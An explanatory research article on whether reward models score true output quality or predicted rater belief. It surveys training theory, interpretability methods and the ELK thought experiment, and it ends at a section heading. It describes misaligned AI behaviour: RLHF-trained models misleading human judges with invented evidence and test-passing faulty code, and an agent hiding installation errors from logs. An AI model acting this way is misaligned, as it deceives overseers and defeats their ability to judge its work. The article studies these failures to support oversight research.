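# Internal evidence about what a reward model tracks: output quality or predicted rater belief

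## Reward models, their raters and the tools for looking inside

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, such as a language model's answers. Developers train it on comparisons that people make between outputs, then use its scores in place of those people's judgments. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or as the signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. This saves a great deal of labour, but it makes the language model depend on whatever the scores measure. That might be how good an answer is, or how good the people who made the comparisons would think it is, and these differ whenever people misjudge.

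### Learning scores from comparisons

The person who does the comparing is the rater. A rater reads a prompt and two outputs, a and b, and picks one. Nobody hands the network a target score, so it has to infer scores from choices, and the usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form:

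P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score the network gives to a. Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the network predicts that the rater will pick a 82% of the time. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked a, the penalty is about 0.20. If the rater picked b, it is about 1.70, and the training step shifts the weights to narrow the gap between the two scores. A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, and adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

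The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each output has some latent strength and that choices reflect it noisily. It leaves open what the strength is a strength in. The textbook describes developers who train with the same loss on pairs where the "chosen" solution is the one with the right answer. There the strength is correctness. With raters' picks, it is whatever moved the raters. (The rater need not be a person, either: according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.)

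Descriptions of reward models switch between treating the score as a measure of output quality and as a prediction of what raters believe. The textbook describes it, in a single sentence, as both the probability that an output is "of high quality" and the probability that it is the chosen one of a pair. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls the scores a proxy for human judgment. This ambiguity is harmless for everyday outputs, which raters mostly judge well.

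### Two proofs

Suppose a rater who wants to reward correct proofs has ten minutes to compare two proofs of a theorem. The first divides by a quantity that may be zero, which makes it wrong, but its notation is clean, each step is introduced clearly, and it ends confidently. The second is correct but clumsy, with its lemmas out of order and a symbol that changes meaning halfway through. The rater misses the error in the first proof and picks it because it is more polished.

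Output quality is how good an output is by the standard the rater means to apply, whether or not the rater can tell. The clumsy proof is better by that standard. Predicted rater belief is the reward model's estimate of how good the rater will think the output is, which is higher for the polished proof. Clean notation and a confident tone are surface cues, properties that can sway a judgment without making the output better. A disagreement case is an output whose quality and rating are known to differ.

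Convincing but incorrect outputs occur in practice. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe how Lightman and colleagues built a large set of step-by-step correctness labels for mathematics. Lightman's team prioritized convincing but incorrect solutions to get more out of each human label.

A mathematician who has spotted the bad division in the polished proof can test a reward model using only its scores for the two proofs. If the polished proof scores higher, that counts against the view that the score tracks quality. The same test works whenever someone can judge the outputs better than the rater can.

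Suppose a proof runs to 400 pages, no available judge can check it, and the reward model gives it a high score. The proof may be good, or it may be the sort of proof that raters would believe, and nobody can tell which. On easier proofs that raters judge well, a model that tracks quality and one that tracks predicted rater belief give the same scores, so even thousands of these proofs can't distinguish them. Cases where raters are wrong and the proof can be checked do provide evidence, but applying it to the 400-page proof means assuming that the network treats hard proofs as it treats easy ones.

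That assumption becomes less reliable in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues note that as reinforcement learning changes the language model, its outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. There is also a formal argument about which of the two hypotheses training favours when raters are mistaken.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general case for looking inside models: two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Output tests do not distinguish the two until something fails in deployment. But to use internal evidence, someone has to establish what a given internal state represents, and can usually do so only on outputs that people are able to check.

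### Layers, states and the reward head

Most reward models begin as language models. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps an internal state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, uses the open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Each of this model's states has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update the states in turn. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which transforms the state at each token separately. Each part adds its result to the state and passes on the sum.

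A language model ends in a layer that turns the last state into a score for every possible next token, tens of thousands of them. To make a reward model, developers swap that layer for a linear one with a single output, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes. This is the reward head:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the final internal state at the last token, after rescaling. The head's weights w form another list of 4,096 numbers, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b cancels out of every comparison. The standard recipe does not use the outputs at earlier tokens.

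The weights w in that equation pick out one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Two final states that differ only in the 4,095 perpendicular directions get the same score. A network can therefore represent the fact that a proof divides by zero without that fact affecting the reward.

### Five tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal state. For the proofs, a researcher would collect the states for a thousand proofs, label each proof valid or invalid, train the classifier on most of the examples and test it on the rest. The results would show whether validity can be predicted from the states at all. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that the researcher has to choose the property beforehand.

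A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A direction that appears to stand for one property is called a feature. The question here is which properties the reward model represents separately. If the dictionary was learned on the final state, multiplying a feature's direction by w shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. But *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) observes that sparse autoencoders typically train on undifferentiated text and learn whatever helps to reconstruct the states. The dictionary may therefore have no feature for the validity of proofs.

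Attribution splits the score into the amounts that each part of the network adds to it. The split is exact because every part adds its output to the state and the head is linear. In a 32-layer model, r is the sum of b and 65 products with w, one for each of the 32 attention parts, one for each of the 32 MLP parts and one for the starting state.

Activation patching tests whether a reward model's score depends on a given part of the model's internal state. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies that part of the state from one run into the other and measures the change in the score. Comparison data suit the method because each pair already supplies the two inputs. Copying from the rejected output's run into the preferred output's run tests whether that part was necessary for the high score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce one.

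Direction removal deletes the component of an internal state that lies along a chosen direction. For a unit vector v, the state h becomes h − (h·v)v, and the rest of the network runs on the result. If the score hardly changes, it depends little on that component. Researchers often take v from a probe. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, train a probe, remove its direction, train another on the remainder and repeat, to remove properties that the network represents along several directions.

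### Contained, represented, used

Three claims about a reward model are easy to confuse, though they differ a lot in strength: the network contains some information, the network represents it in usable form, and the score depends on it.

The states at the first layer contain every word of the proof, so they also contain its validity, but only in the sense that a good enough mathematician could work it out from them, as they could from the proof on paper. A powerful probe might do some of that work itself, or simply memorise its training examples, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang devised a control for memorising, which Belinkov describes. They train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do well by this measure, while more flexible ones do badly.

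To represent a property in usable form, a state must also allow some simple rule to recover it, which suggests that earlier layers have already done the difficult computation. How simple the rule must be is a matter of choice, and *Conditional probing* (2021) makes that choice explicit by defining a probe as a member of a stated family of functions. Linear functions are a good choice for reward models because the reward head is also linear, so a head with different weights could have rewarded anything a linear probe can read from the final state.

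*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the philosopher Harding counts information as represented only if the system uses it to perform its task. A probe's accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from those models. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes read well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. But probes do sometimes find what a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's states, and the model improved on examples that tested the grammatical property the probe read.

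In the case of the two proofs, a reward model could represent validity in a form that a linear probe reads easily and still score the polished proof higher, because w points in a different direction. It would be true that the model "represents correctness", but this would not show that its score depends on validity. Showing that requires changing the model's state and measuring the effect on the score, by patching or direction removal. Attribution is not enough, even though its arithmetic is exact. Altering one part also alters what later parts compute, and Nadaf warns that a part's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of changing that part.

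### Reward models in use in 2026

*RRC* (2026) sorts mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which map an internal state to a number as above, and generative ones, which produce their judgment as text. Skywork-Reward is a simple discriminative model, with one head and one w.

Other discriminative models have several heads. ArmoRM, also open, scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions instead, which is adequate for aggregate analysis but could mislead on any particular prompt. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026) departs further from the simple equation. It pools the states of the last 50 output tokens, feeds them to a separate small transformer for each objective and adds up the predicted labels. With this design, a researcher cannot cleanly identify one direction that the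 head reads.

Some generative models take as their reward the probability of a single word such as "yes". The output weights for "yes" minus those for "no" can serve as w, so the tools for scalar heads also work on these models with small changes. Models that write a critique before the verdict are harder to handle, partly because their score can vary between runs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 100 scores for one answer from each of several models. ArmoRM returned the same number every time, while the scores from DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative model, varied around one verdict because of the randomness in sampling its text. This is a single example, but sampling can cause the same variation in other models that write critiques. The critique is also an output, so reading it can't replace examining the internal states that produced it. Wu also lists hybrids, with one head for a number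 and another for a critique.

All five tools need access to the network's internal states, and two of them also need to overwrite those states during a run. Barez and colleagues note that black-box deployments often allow neither kind of access. The reward models inside the leading companies' training pipelines are closed to this kind of study, as Nadaf says, so outside researchers work on models with published weights. Nadaf uses two, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, which have about eight billion parameters each. Outsiders cannot check whether findings from these models extend to the private models that train commercial systems.

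## Why training on human judgments favours predicting the rater

The penalty that trains a reward model depends on which output the rater picked, whether or not she was right to pick it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the rater acts on mistaken beliefs and the supply of comparisons is unlimited, the learned score of an output is the value that the rater believes it has.

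### What the comparisons reveal

Their setting is an AI agent that carries out a task, such as installing software on someone's computer. Write s for the full sequence of states that the computer passes through. The true return G(s) is the total reward for that sequence by the rater's own values, so it corresponds to output quality. The rater does not see s. She sees an observation O(s), such as a log file, and different sequences can leave identical logs. After seeing an observation o, she gives each sequence s a probability B(s|o) of having happened. The value she expects is the true return averaged over those probabilities:

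(B·G)(o) = sum over s of B(s|o) × G(s)

Given two observations o and o′, she chooses by these expected values:

P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

This is the Bradley-Terry model with believed values as the strengths. The positive number β sets how consistently the rater follows her own estimates. When β is close to zero, she chooses almost at random, and when it is large, she nearly always picks the output she believes is better.

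Standard training takes no account of the rater's limited view. It looks for a score for each sequence such that the sigmoid of β times the difference in scores matches how often she picks one over the other. Inverting the sigmoid turns each choice frequency P into a difference in scores, log(P / (1 − P)) / β, and by the formula above this equals the difference in believed values. Fixing one sequence as a reference then determines the scores of all the others, up to a shared constant:

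G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

So the learned return of a sequence is the return that the rater would expect it to have, given what she sees of it. The true return G affects the learned return only through her beliefs. The derivation assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given sequence always looks the same to her.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and J_obs is the average of G_obs over the sequences that a policy produces. Proposition 4.1 shows that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy counts as optimal under training on these scores if it maximises J_obs. Training therefore favours whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a sequence s as max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error as max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). In their software example, the agent can keep error messages out of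 the log. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, hiding a failed installation raises both G_obs and the overestimation error.

### An example with two answers

In an invented example, a rater compares two answers to a question. One is correct but plain (G = 1), and the other is wrong but polished (G = 0). She thinks the plain answer is correct with probability 0.4 and the polished one with probability 0.7. Because a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, these probabilities are also her believed values. She underestimates the plain answer by 0.6 and overestimates the polished one by 0.7. With β = 5, she picks the correct answer with probability sigmoid(5 × (0.4 − 0.7)) = sigmoid(−1.5), or about 18% of the time.

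Two hypothetical reward models both use β = 5. One scores the answers by the rater's belief, so it predicts the 18% exactly. Its expected penalty is 0.18 × 1.70 + 0.82 × 0.20, or about 0.475 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No model can do better on this pair, because the remaining penalty comes from the rater's own inconsistency. The other model scores the answers by quality. It predicts that she will pick the correct answer 99.3% of the time, and each time she doesn't, the penalty is about 5.01. Its expected penalty is about 4.09 nats.

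Fixing β puts the quality model at a slight disadvantage, since a real reward model can adjust the scale of its scores. On this pair, its lowest possible penalty without ranking the wrong answer higher is 0.69, which it gets by scoring both answers the same. That is still worse than 0.475, but the difference is much smaller.

The difference shrinks further if raters are usually right. Suppose only one comparison in a hundred is like this one, and in the other 99 the rater gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.2. A quality model that uses the best single scale for all pairs then has an average loss of about 0.159 nats per comparison, against 0.136 for the belief model. With unlimited data, this 0.023-nat advantage is enough for training to favour the belief model, but with limited data it may not be.

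### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues describes how far a developer could undo the rater's mistakes by knowing what she believed. Suppose a learner knows B exactly and uses the right formula for the rater's choices. The return functions that fit all of her choices are those of the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is any function that meets two conditions. Its expected value under the rater's beliefs is zero for every observation, so adding it changes none of her choices, and some assignment of rewards to states produces it. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions G′ the ambiguity.

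Their small example has three options, a, b and c, of which a and c look the same to the rater. If she thinks a and c are equally likely when she sees either, their values affect her choices only through their average. Raising a's value by 10 and lowering c's by 10 would leave her choices unchanged. A learner could therefore conclude that a is the best option when it is the worst.

In other cases there is no ambiguity, and knowing B is enough to recover G. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed B then cause only small errors in the recovered return. In their four simulated software cases, standard training never found the truly optimal policy. A learner that modelled the rater's limited view found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

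Ordinary reward model training includes no such model of the rater. Even if it did, a learner could not choose among the functions that fit without further assumptions or inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some solutions over others), as Lang and colleagues point out. If a reward model tracks quality where raters are consistently wrong, something other than the comparisons must be part of the reason.

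### When the rater has read everything

In the theorem, the learner sees more than the rater does, but with written answers, the rater and the reward model read the same words. Lang and colleagues note that their model reduces to the ordinary one, with G_obs equal to G, if the rater observes everything and believes what she observes. Taken literally, the 2024 result therefore doesn't cover the polished proof from the previous section, because the rater has the whole proof in front of her and lacks only the competence or time to check it.

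Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extended the theory to this kind of gap. In their model, the rater judges an output by its features, the high-level properties she cares about. Each feature has a true strength in the output and a strength that she believes it has. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each weighted by how much she values that feature. Her feedback is the same weighted sum of the believed strengths. In one of their examples, the output is an attempted proof and the relevant feature is correctness, which the rater may not be competent to assess. The believed and true strengths can differ even when she sees the whole output. The 2024 model is a special case of this one.

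The derivation of G_obs also applies to text. It assumes only that the rater assigns some value to each output and chooses between two outputs with probability given by the sigmoid of the difference in value. The algebra is the same whether she misjudged the value because the log was incomplete or because she couldn't follow the proof. The two-answer example relies on this.

Correcting for her beliefs is harder with text. In the example, a learner that knew the probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 could work backwards from the 18% and infer that she values a correct answer 1 unit more than a wrong one. To use that, it would still have to know which answers are correct, which her beliefs don't reveal. Lang and Forré initially assume that the learner knows the true strength of every feature. They then relax this assumption and suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply the features, a preliminary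 proposal they have not tested.

Two installations that leave the same log must get the same learned return, because the observations are identical. This argument doesn't apply to two different proofs. They are different observations, so a network can give them different scores for a reason that the rater missed. If raters always miss that reason, training doesn't reward the network for using it, but the data doesn't prevent it from doing so.

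Predicting the rater may also be harder with text. A network predicting how someone will judge a log can ignore whatever the log omits, but to predict whether someone will notice a division error, it may first have to find the error and then estimate how noticeable it is. A reward model could therefore compute quality as a step in predicting the rater's belief. The theorem cannot rule this out, because it concerns only the scores that result from training.

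The formula for the rater's choices is also idealised. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values who calculates expected returns, and they acknowledge that real people do not behave this way. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. They also construct a case in which two outcomes look alike and no pattern of choices by the rater would lead standard training to the best policy.

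### Random and systematic error

The argument requires raters to be wrong in a consistent direction, not just occasionally. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the standard reasoning that if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference, the noise averages out with enough labels and the fitted model approaches that preference. The paper contrasts this with cases where the rater's state shifts, so that the labels no longer share one stable target.

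A rater who would pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, but clicks at random on a fifth of her comparisons, ends up picking the better answer 82% of the time. The random clicks shrink the gap between the learned scores from about 2.2 to 1.5, but the better answer still scores higher. By contrast, the rater in the two-answer example picks the correct answer 18% of the time. Collecting more labels from her, or from others who share her beliefs, only gives a more precise estimate of that 18%.

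A pool of raters usually makes both kinds of error. If one person overrates long answers and another underrates them, their errors may partly cancel. If most raters overrate long answers, the reward model can learn to do the same. So the errors that matter for whether the model tracks quality or predicted rater belief are those that many raters share and that depend on features a network can detect in the output.

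A rater's errors of belief would do no harm on average if she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned as an ideal Bayesian about its environment. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would then equal the policy's true average return. She could still misjudge individual sequences, but her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. They call these conditions unrealistic, and a rater facing a language model whose outputs change during training is even further from meeting them.

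### Evidence that raters err systematically

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained language models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to write programs, then hired people to judge the outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues determined the right answers separately, using readers without time limits and full sets of program tests.

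The experiments used three rewards. For reading comprehension, one reward model imitated people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and another learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was a fixed rule that a program had to pass the two simplest tests for its problem. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but human approval rose, and people accepted wrong outputs much more often.

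| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns count only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training. If the judges had made errors at random, they would have approved wrong outputs at about the same rate however the outputs were written. The rate rose by 18 to 24 points, so their errors depended on the outputs. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

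The programming reward also allows a rough comparison between predicting the rater and measuring quality. Wen and colleagues chose it after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this reward and at 0.49 with true correctness. Two judges' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. A crude imitation of the judges' habits therefore predicted their verdicts better than correctness did, as in the two-answer example. But this compares two fixed rules, and a trained network might have learned neither.

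*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises serious doubts about the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story in question. The language model received such a short extract that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real judges often have limited information too, but the original paper does not mention this.

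Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it stayed near 50%. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, which suggests that the stories accounted for most of the gain.

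This replication weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the replication does not directly challenge the finding that people's errors depended on how the outputs were written. It also gives some support to the quality hypothesis, because a reward model trained on general human preferences led the language model towards correct answers once it had the story. This support is limited because a reward model that predicted a careful reader's beliefs would have done the same.

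*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports systematic errors in people's evaluations of language model answers over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat density and large numbers of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A reward model could easily learn these surface cues. The evaluators also disagreed with one another and changed their standards between rounds, so some of their error may average out.

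*RLHS* (2025) reports a simulated marketplace experiment in which people rated the help they got from a model trained on immediate feedback. People were significantly less satisfied when they learned how their decisions had turned out. The immediate ratings had overstated the value of the help, and reward models usually learn from ratings of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues as showing that raters' preferences can also lean towards responses that agree with them.

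### Limited data and pretraining

Lang and colleagues assume the learner has the choice probabilities for every possible pair. Real training sets cover a tiny fraction of possible outputs, and many networks could fit the same training set about equally well. So the theorem does not determine how a network trained on shorter proofs would score the 400-page proof.

Limited data could favour scoring by quality. If one comparison in a hundred is a disagreement case, as in one version of the example, a training set of 10,000 comparisons has only about 100 cases from which the network can learn what misleads raters. That might be easy if a single cue such as polish explains all 100. But if each involves a different subtle mistake, the network may do better to treat them as noise and keep scoring by quality, despite the slightly higher penalty.

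Pretraining also affects which solution is easier to learn. If the language model that a reward model starts from already represents whether a proof is valid, training can connect that representation to the score fairly easily, whereas learning the rater's particular blind spots might take many more examples. But the pretraining text is also full of arguments that persuaded people and mistakes that readers missed, so the network may start with a good model of human judgment as well. A cue such as length is easier to learn than the validity of a proof because it takes almost no computation. A preference for simple solutions could therefore favour either hypothesis, depending on what the network already represents and which mistakes its raters make.

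## What each hypothesis predicts inside the network

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment in which two systems fit the same training data but compute their answers differently. These differences suggest what to look for inside a reward model.

### The guarded diamond

An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its plans involve too many sensors and motors for the owner to follow, so she relies on a predictor. This is a network that takes the camera feed and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. She judges plans by their predicted videos, but some plans produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

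In such cases the predictor must represent what the owner can't see. If it predicts a video of a safe diamond because a thief will put a screen in front of the camera, something in its internal state has to stand for the screen. Getting a network to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge. An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra output head on the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and the hope is that a reporter trained on those will also answer honestly about situations they don't understand.

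Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the owner has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for a diamond, uses the result to work out the owner's variable, and answers from that. The human simulator uses only the plan and the videos, and answers with what a person who had seen them would conclude.

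Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. But when a thief tampers with the camera and leaves no visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who wrote the training answers made even one mistake, the simulator would fit the data better, because it would make the same mistake.

The translator depends on the variables that the predictor uses to locate the diamond, while the simulator depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. If a researcher with access to the network changed the variables for the diamond's position but left the video alone, only the translator's answer would change. Christiano and colleagues considered training penalties based on differences like these, including a penalty for depending on variables that the predictor computes late,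 but found none that rules out every bad reporter.

A "human simulator" need not aim to please people, despite what the name suggests. On another reading, its fault is that it does its own reasoning instead of using what the predictor has already worked out. A reporter that learned its own way of judging videos would have this fault even if it reasoned nothing like a person and all its training answers were right. It could do only as well on hard cases as its own reasoning allowed, and the easy cases never required that reasoning to be very good. The predictor learned from camera footage, so human understanding doesn't limit it in the same way.

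### From the vault to reward models

A reward model has no separate predictor, but pretraining may similarly give the network a representation of a flaw that raters would miss. A reward model that resembled the direct translator would base its score on that representation, while one that resembled the human simulator would base its score on an estimate of what the rater will conclude.

The vault and the reward model differ in the quality of their training data. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes. Developers could get close to this by keeping only the questions that people can answer with great confidence. The 2021 report discusses error rates as low as one in a billion. Its rule of thumb is that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable.

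Developers train a reward model explicitly on human judgments, and they cannot easily filter out the mistaken ones, because raters have to choose between whatever outputs they receive, including convincing wrong answers. In the vault example, predicting human answers is an unintended way to fit the data, but for a reward model it is the training objective.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* draws a similar distinction between an intended policy, which answers honestly, and an instrumental policy, which gives whatever answers get a low loss. Predictable errors in the training data favour the instrumental policy. A comment below the post suggests that developers train on comparisons instead of written answers and use only the comparisons they are confident about, a filter that ordinary preference data lacks.

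On one reading, the simulator's fault is that it reasons for itself, and a reward model could have the same fault. Suppose a reward model learns its own rough method of checking validity from short proofs, and the method misses the flaw in the 400-page proof even though the pretrained network represents it. The model's score would still be an estimate of quality, but a poor one, so evidence that a reward model tracks quality doesn't show that its estimates are accurate.

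### Four ways to compute a score

A network could match raters' beliefs in several ways, so asking only whether it tracks "quality" or "belief" leaves out some possibilities. The two proofs from the earlier example can illustrate four candidate mechanisms. The clumsy valid proof is worth 1, but the rater values it at 0.4. The polished invalid proof is worth 0, but she values it at 0.7.

In *quality scoring*, the head reads an estimate of quality. The clumsy proof scores 1 and the polished one scores 0.

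In *corrected quality*, the network estimates quality and then adjusts the estimate to reflect the mistakes raters usually make. It starts with the same estimates, 1 for the clumsy proof and 0 for the polished one. It subtracts 0.6 from the clumsy proof's score because raters mark down untidy work, and adds 0.7 to the polished proof's score because they will probably miss the bad division. The final scores are 0.4 and 0.7.

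In *approval prediction*, the network estimates how a rater will react without first estimating quality. To get 0.4 and 0.7, it might represent that the argument is easy to follow, or that a reader with ten minutes would skip the third line.

In *cue counting*, the network adds up surface cues. Both proofs might get 0.4 for having the usual layout of a proof, and the polished proof might get 0.3 more for its clean notation and confident ending.

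*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, includes a simple cue-counting score called the Confidence Theater Score, which measures how lawyerly an answer looks, whether or not it is correct. The study tracks this score alongside true correctness and uses neither for training. The score is a weighted sum of surface measures, including citations and length, converted to a number between 0 and 1. It depends almost entirely on length, and an extra citation hardly changes it. Nothing in the formula represents a reader, but the score will still predict readers' approval if they tend to trust long answers.

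So three of the four mechanisms can reproduce the rater's believed values, which unlimited training favours (G_obs in the earlier notation). The table shows what a researcher would expect to find inside the network under each.

| Mechanism | Can a probe read correctness? | Does the score depend on correctness? | Are there features about raters? | What if the model's estimate of the rater's competence rises? |
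|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scoring | Yes | Yes | None needed | No change |
| Corrected quality | Yes | Yes, but the correction offsets part of the effect | Yes, at least for typical mistakes | Scores move towards quality |
| Approval prediction | Probably, because of pretraining | Only where raters would notice the difference | Yes | Scores move towards an expert's verdict |
| Cue counting | Probably, because of pretraining | No | None needed | No change |

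To run the experiment in the last column, a researcher could either find a direction that represents the reader's expertise and shift the internal state along it, or state in the prompt that a specialist will grade the answer. Under the corrected-quality hypothesis, an expert rater needs less correction, so the two scores should move from 0.4 and 0.7 towards 1 and 0.

A null result from this experiment would be weak evidence. Preference data often doesn't identify the rater, so a network could learn fixed corrections for the average rater and have no estimate of rater competence for the experiment to change. A positive result from the prompt version would also be ambiguous. A good answer for a specialist may differ from a good answer for a beginner, so the score could change because the standard of quality had changed.

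A real network may also combine mechanisms. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messy and to use different methods in different situations. A reward model might, for example, check arithmetic properly but judge essays by surface cues. The boundary between approval prediction and corrected quality is also blurry, because a network may have to find an error before it can estimate whether a rater will notice it. The network is closer to corrected quality the more its score depends on having found the error.

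### What probes and feature lists leave open

Quality scoring and corrected quality both involve computing an estimate of quality, so a probe trained on valid and invalid proofs would find that estimate under either hypothesis. Decodable correctness therefore doesn't favor one over the other. They differ in how the network uses the estimate afterwards, which the probe doesn't measure.

A probe may also detect quality when the score doesn't use it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes on language models predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. If a language model already represents correctness, a reward model built from it may keep that representation whatever its head rewards. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) similarly reports that when language models choose between candidate answers,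 a linear probe can recover the right label even when the model's scores favour the wrong one.

Suppose a researcher searches a reward model with a sparse autoencoder and finds no features that represent a reader, a reader's expertise or the chance that an error will escape notice. If the search was good enough to find such features, their absence would count against approval prediction and corrected quality. But it would not show that the model tracks quality, because cue counting can reproduce raters' beliefs without representing a rater.

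Finding rater features wouldn't show that the reward model tracks predicted rater belief, because pretraining may already have given the network a model of human judgment. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse the predictor's existing model of human behaviour. A reward model could do the same, or leave that knowledge unused.

Nadaf proposes the head's weight vector w as the natural axis for every interpretability question about a reward model. This is a sensible starting point, but under all four mechanisms the final state has some component along w, and on ordinary proofs that component will look much the same whether it represents quality or expected approval. To tell the mechanisms apart, one has to trace how earlier layers produced that component.

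Even full access to those layers might not be enough. After publishing the vault thought experiment, the Alignment Research Center looked for ways to detect different mechanisms inside a predictor. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets the goal of separating cases where the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it will only appear to. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether this is always possible, using an example from number theory. The Fermat test for whether n is prime takes a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), whichever a the tester picks, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

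A network that had learned only the Fermat test would represent that a number passes, but might have no state that separates 561 from the primes. Similarly, valid proofs and a few invalid ones could put a reward model in the same "this proof checks out" state for different reasons. Better primality tests exist, and the post's author knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. But the author gave only about a 20% chance that a general guarantee is true and strong enough to solve the vault problem.

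### Varying correctness and persuasiveness separately

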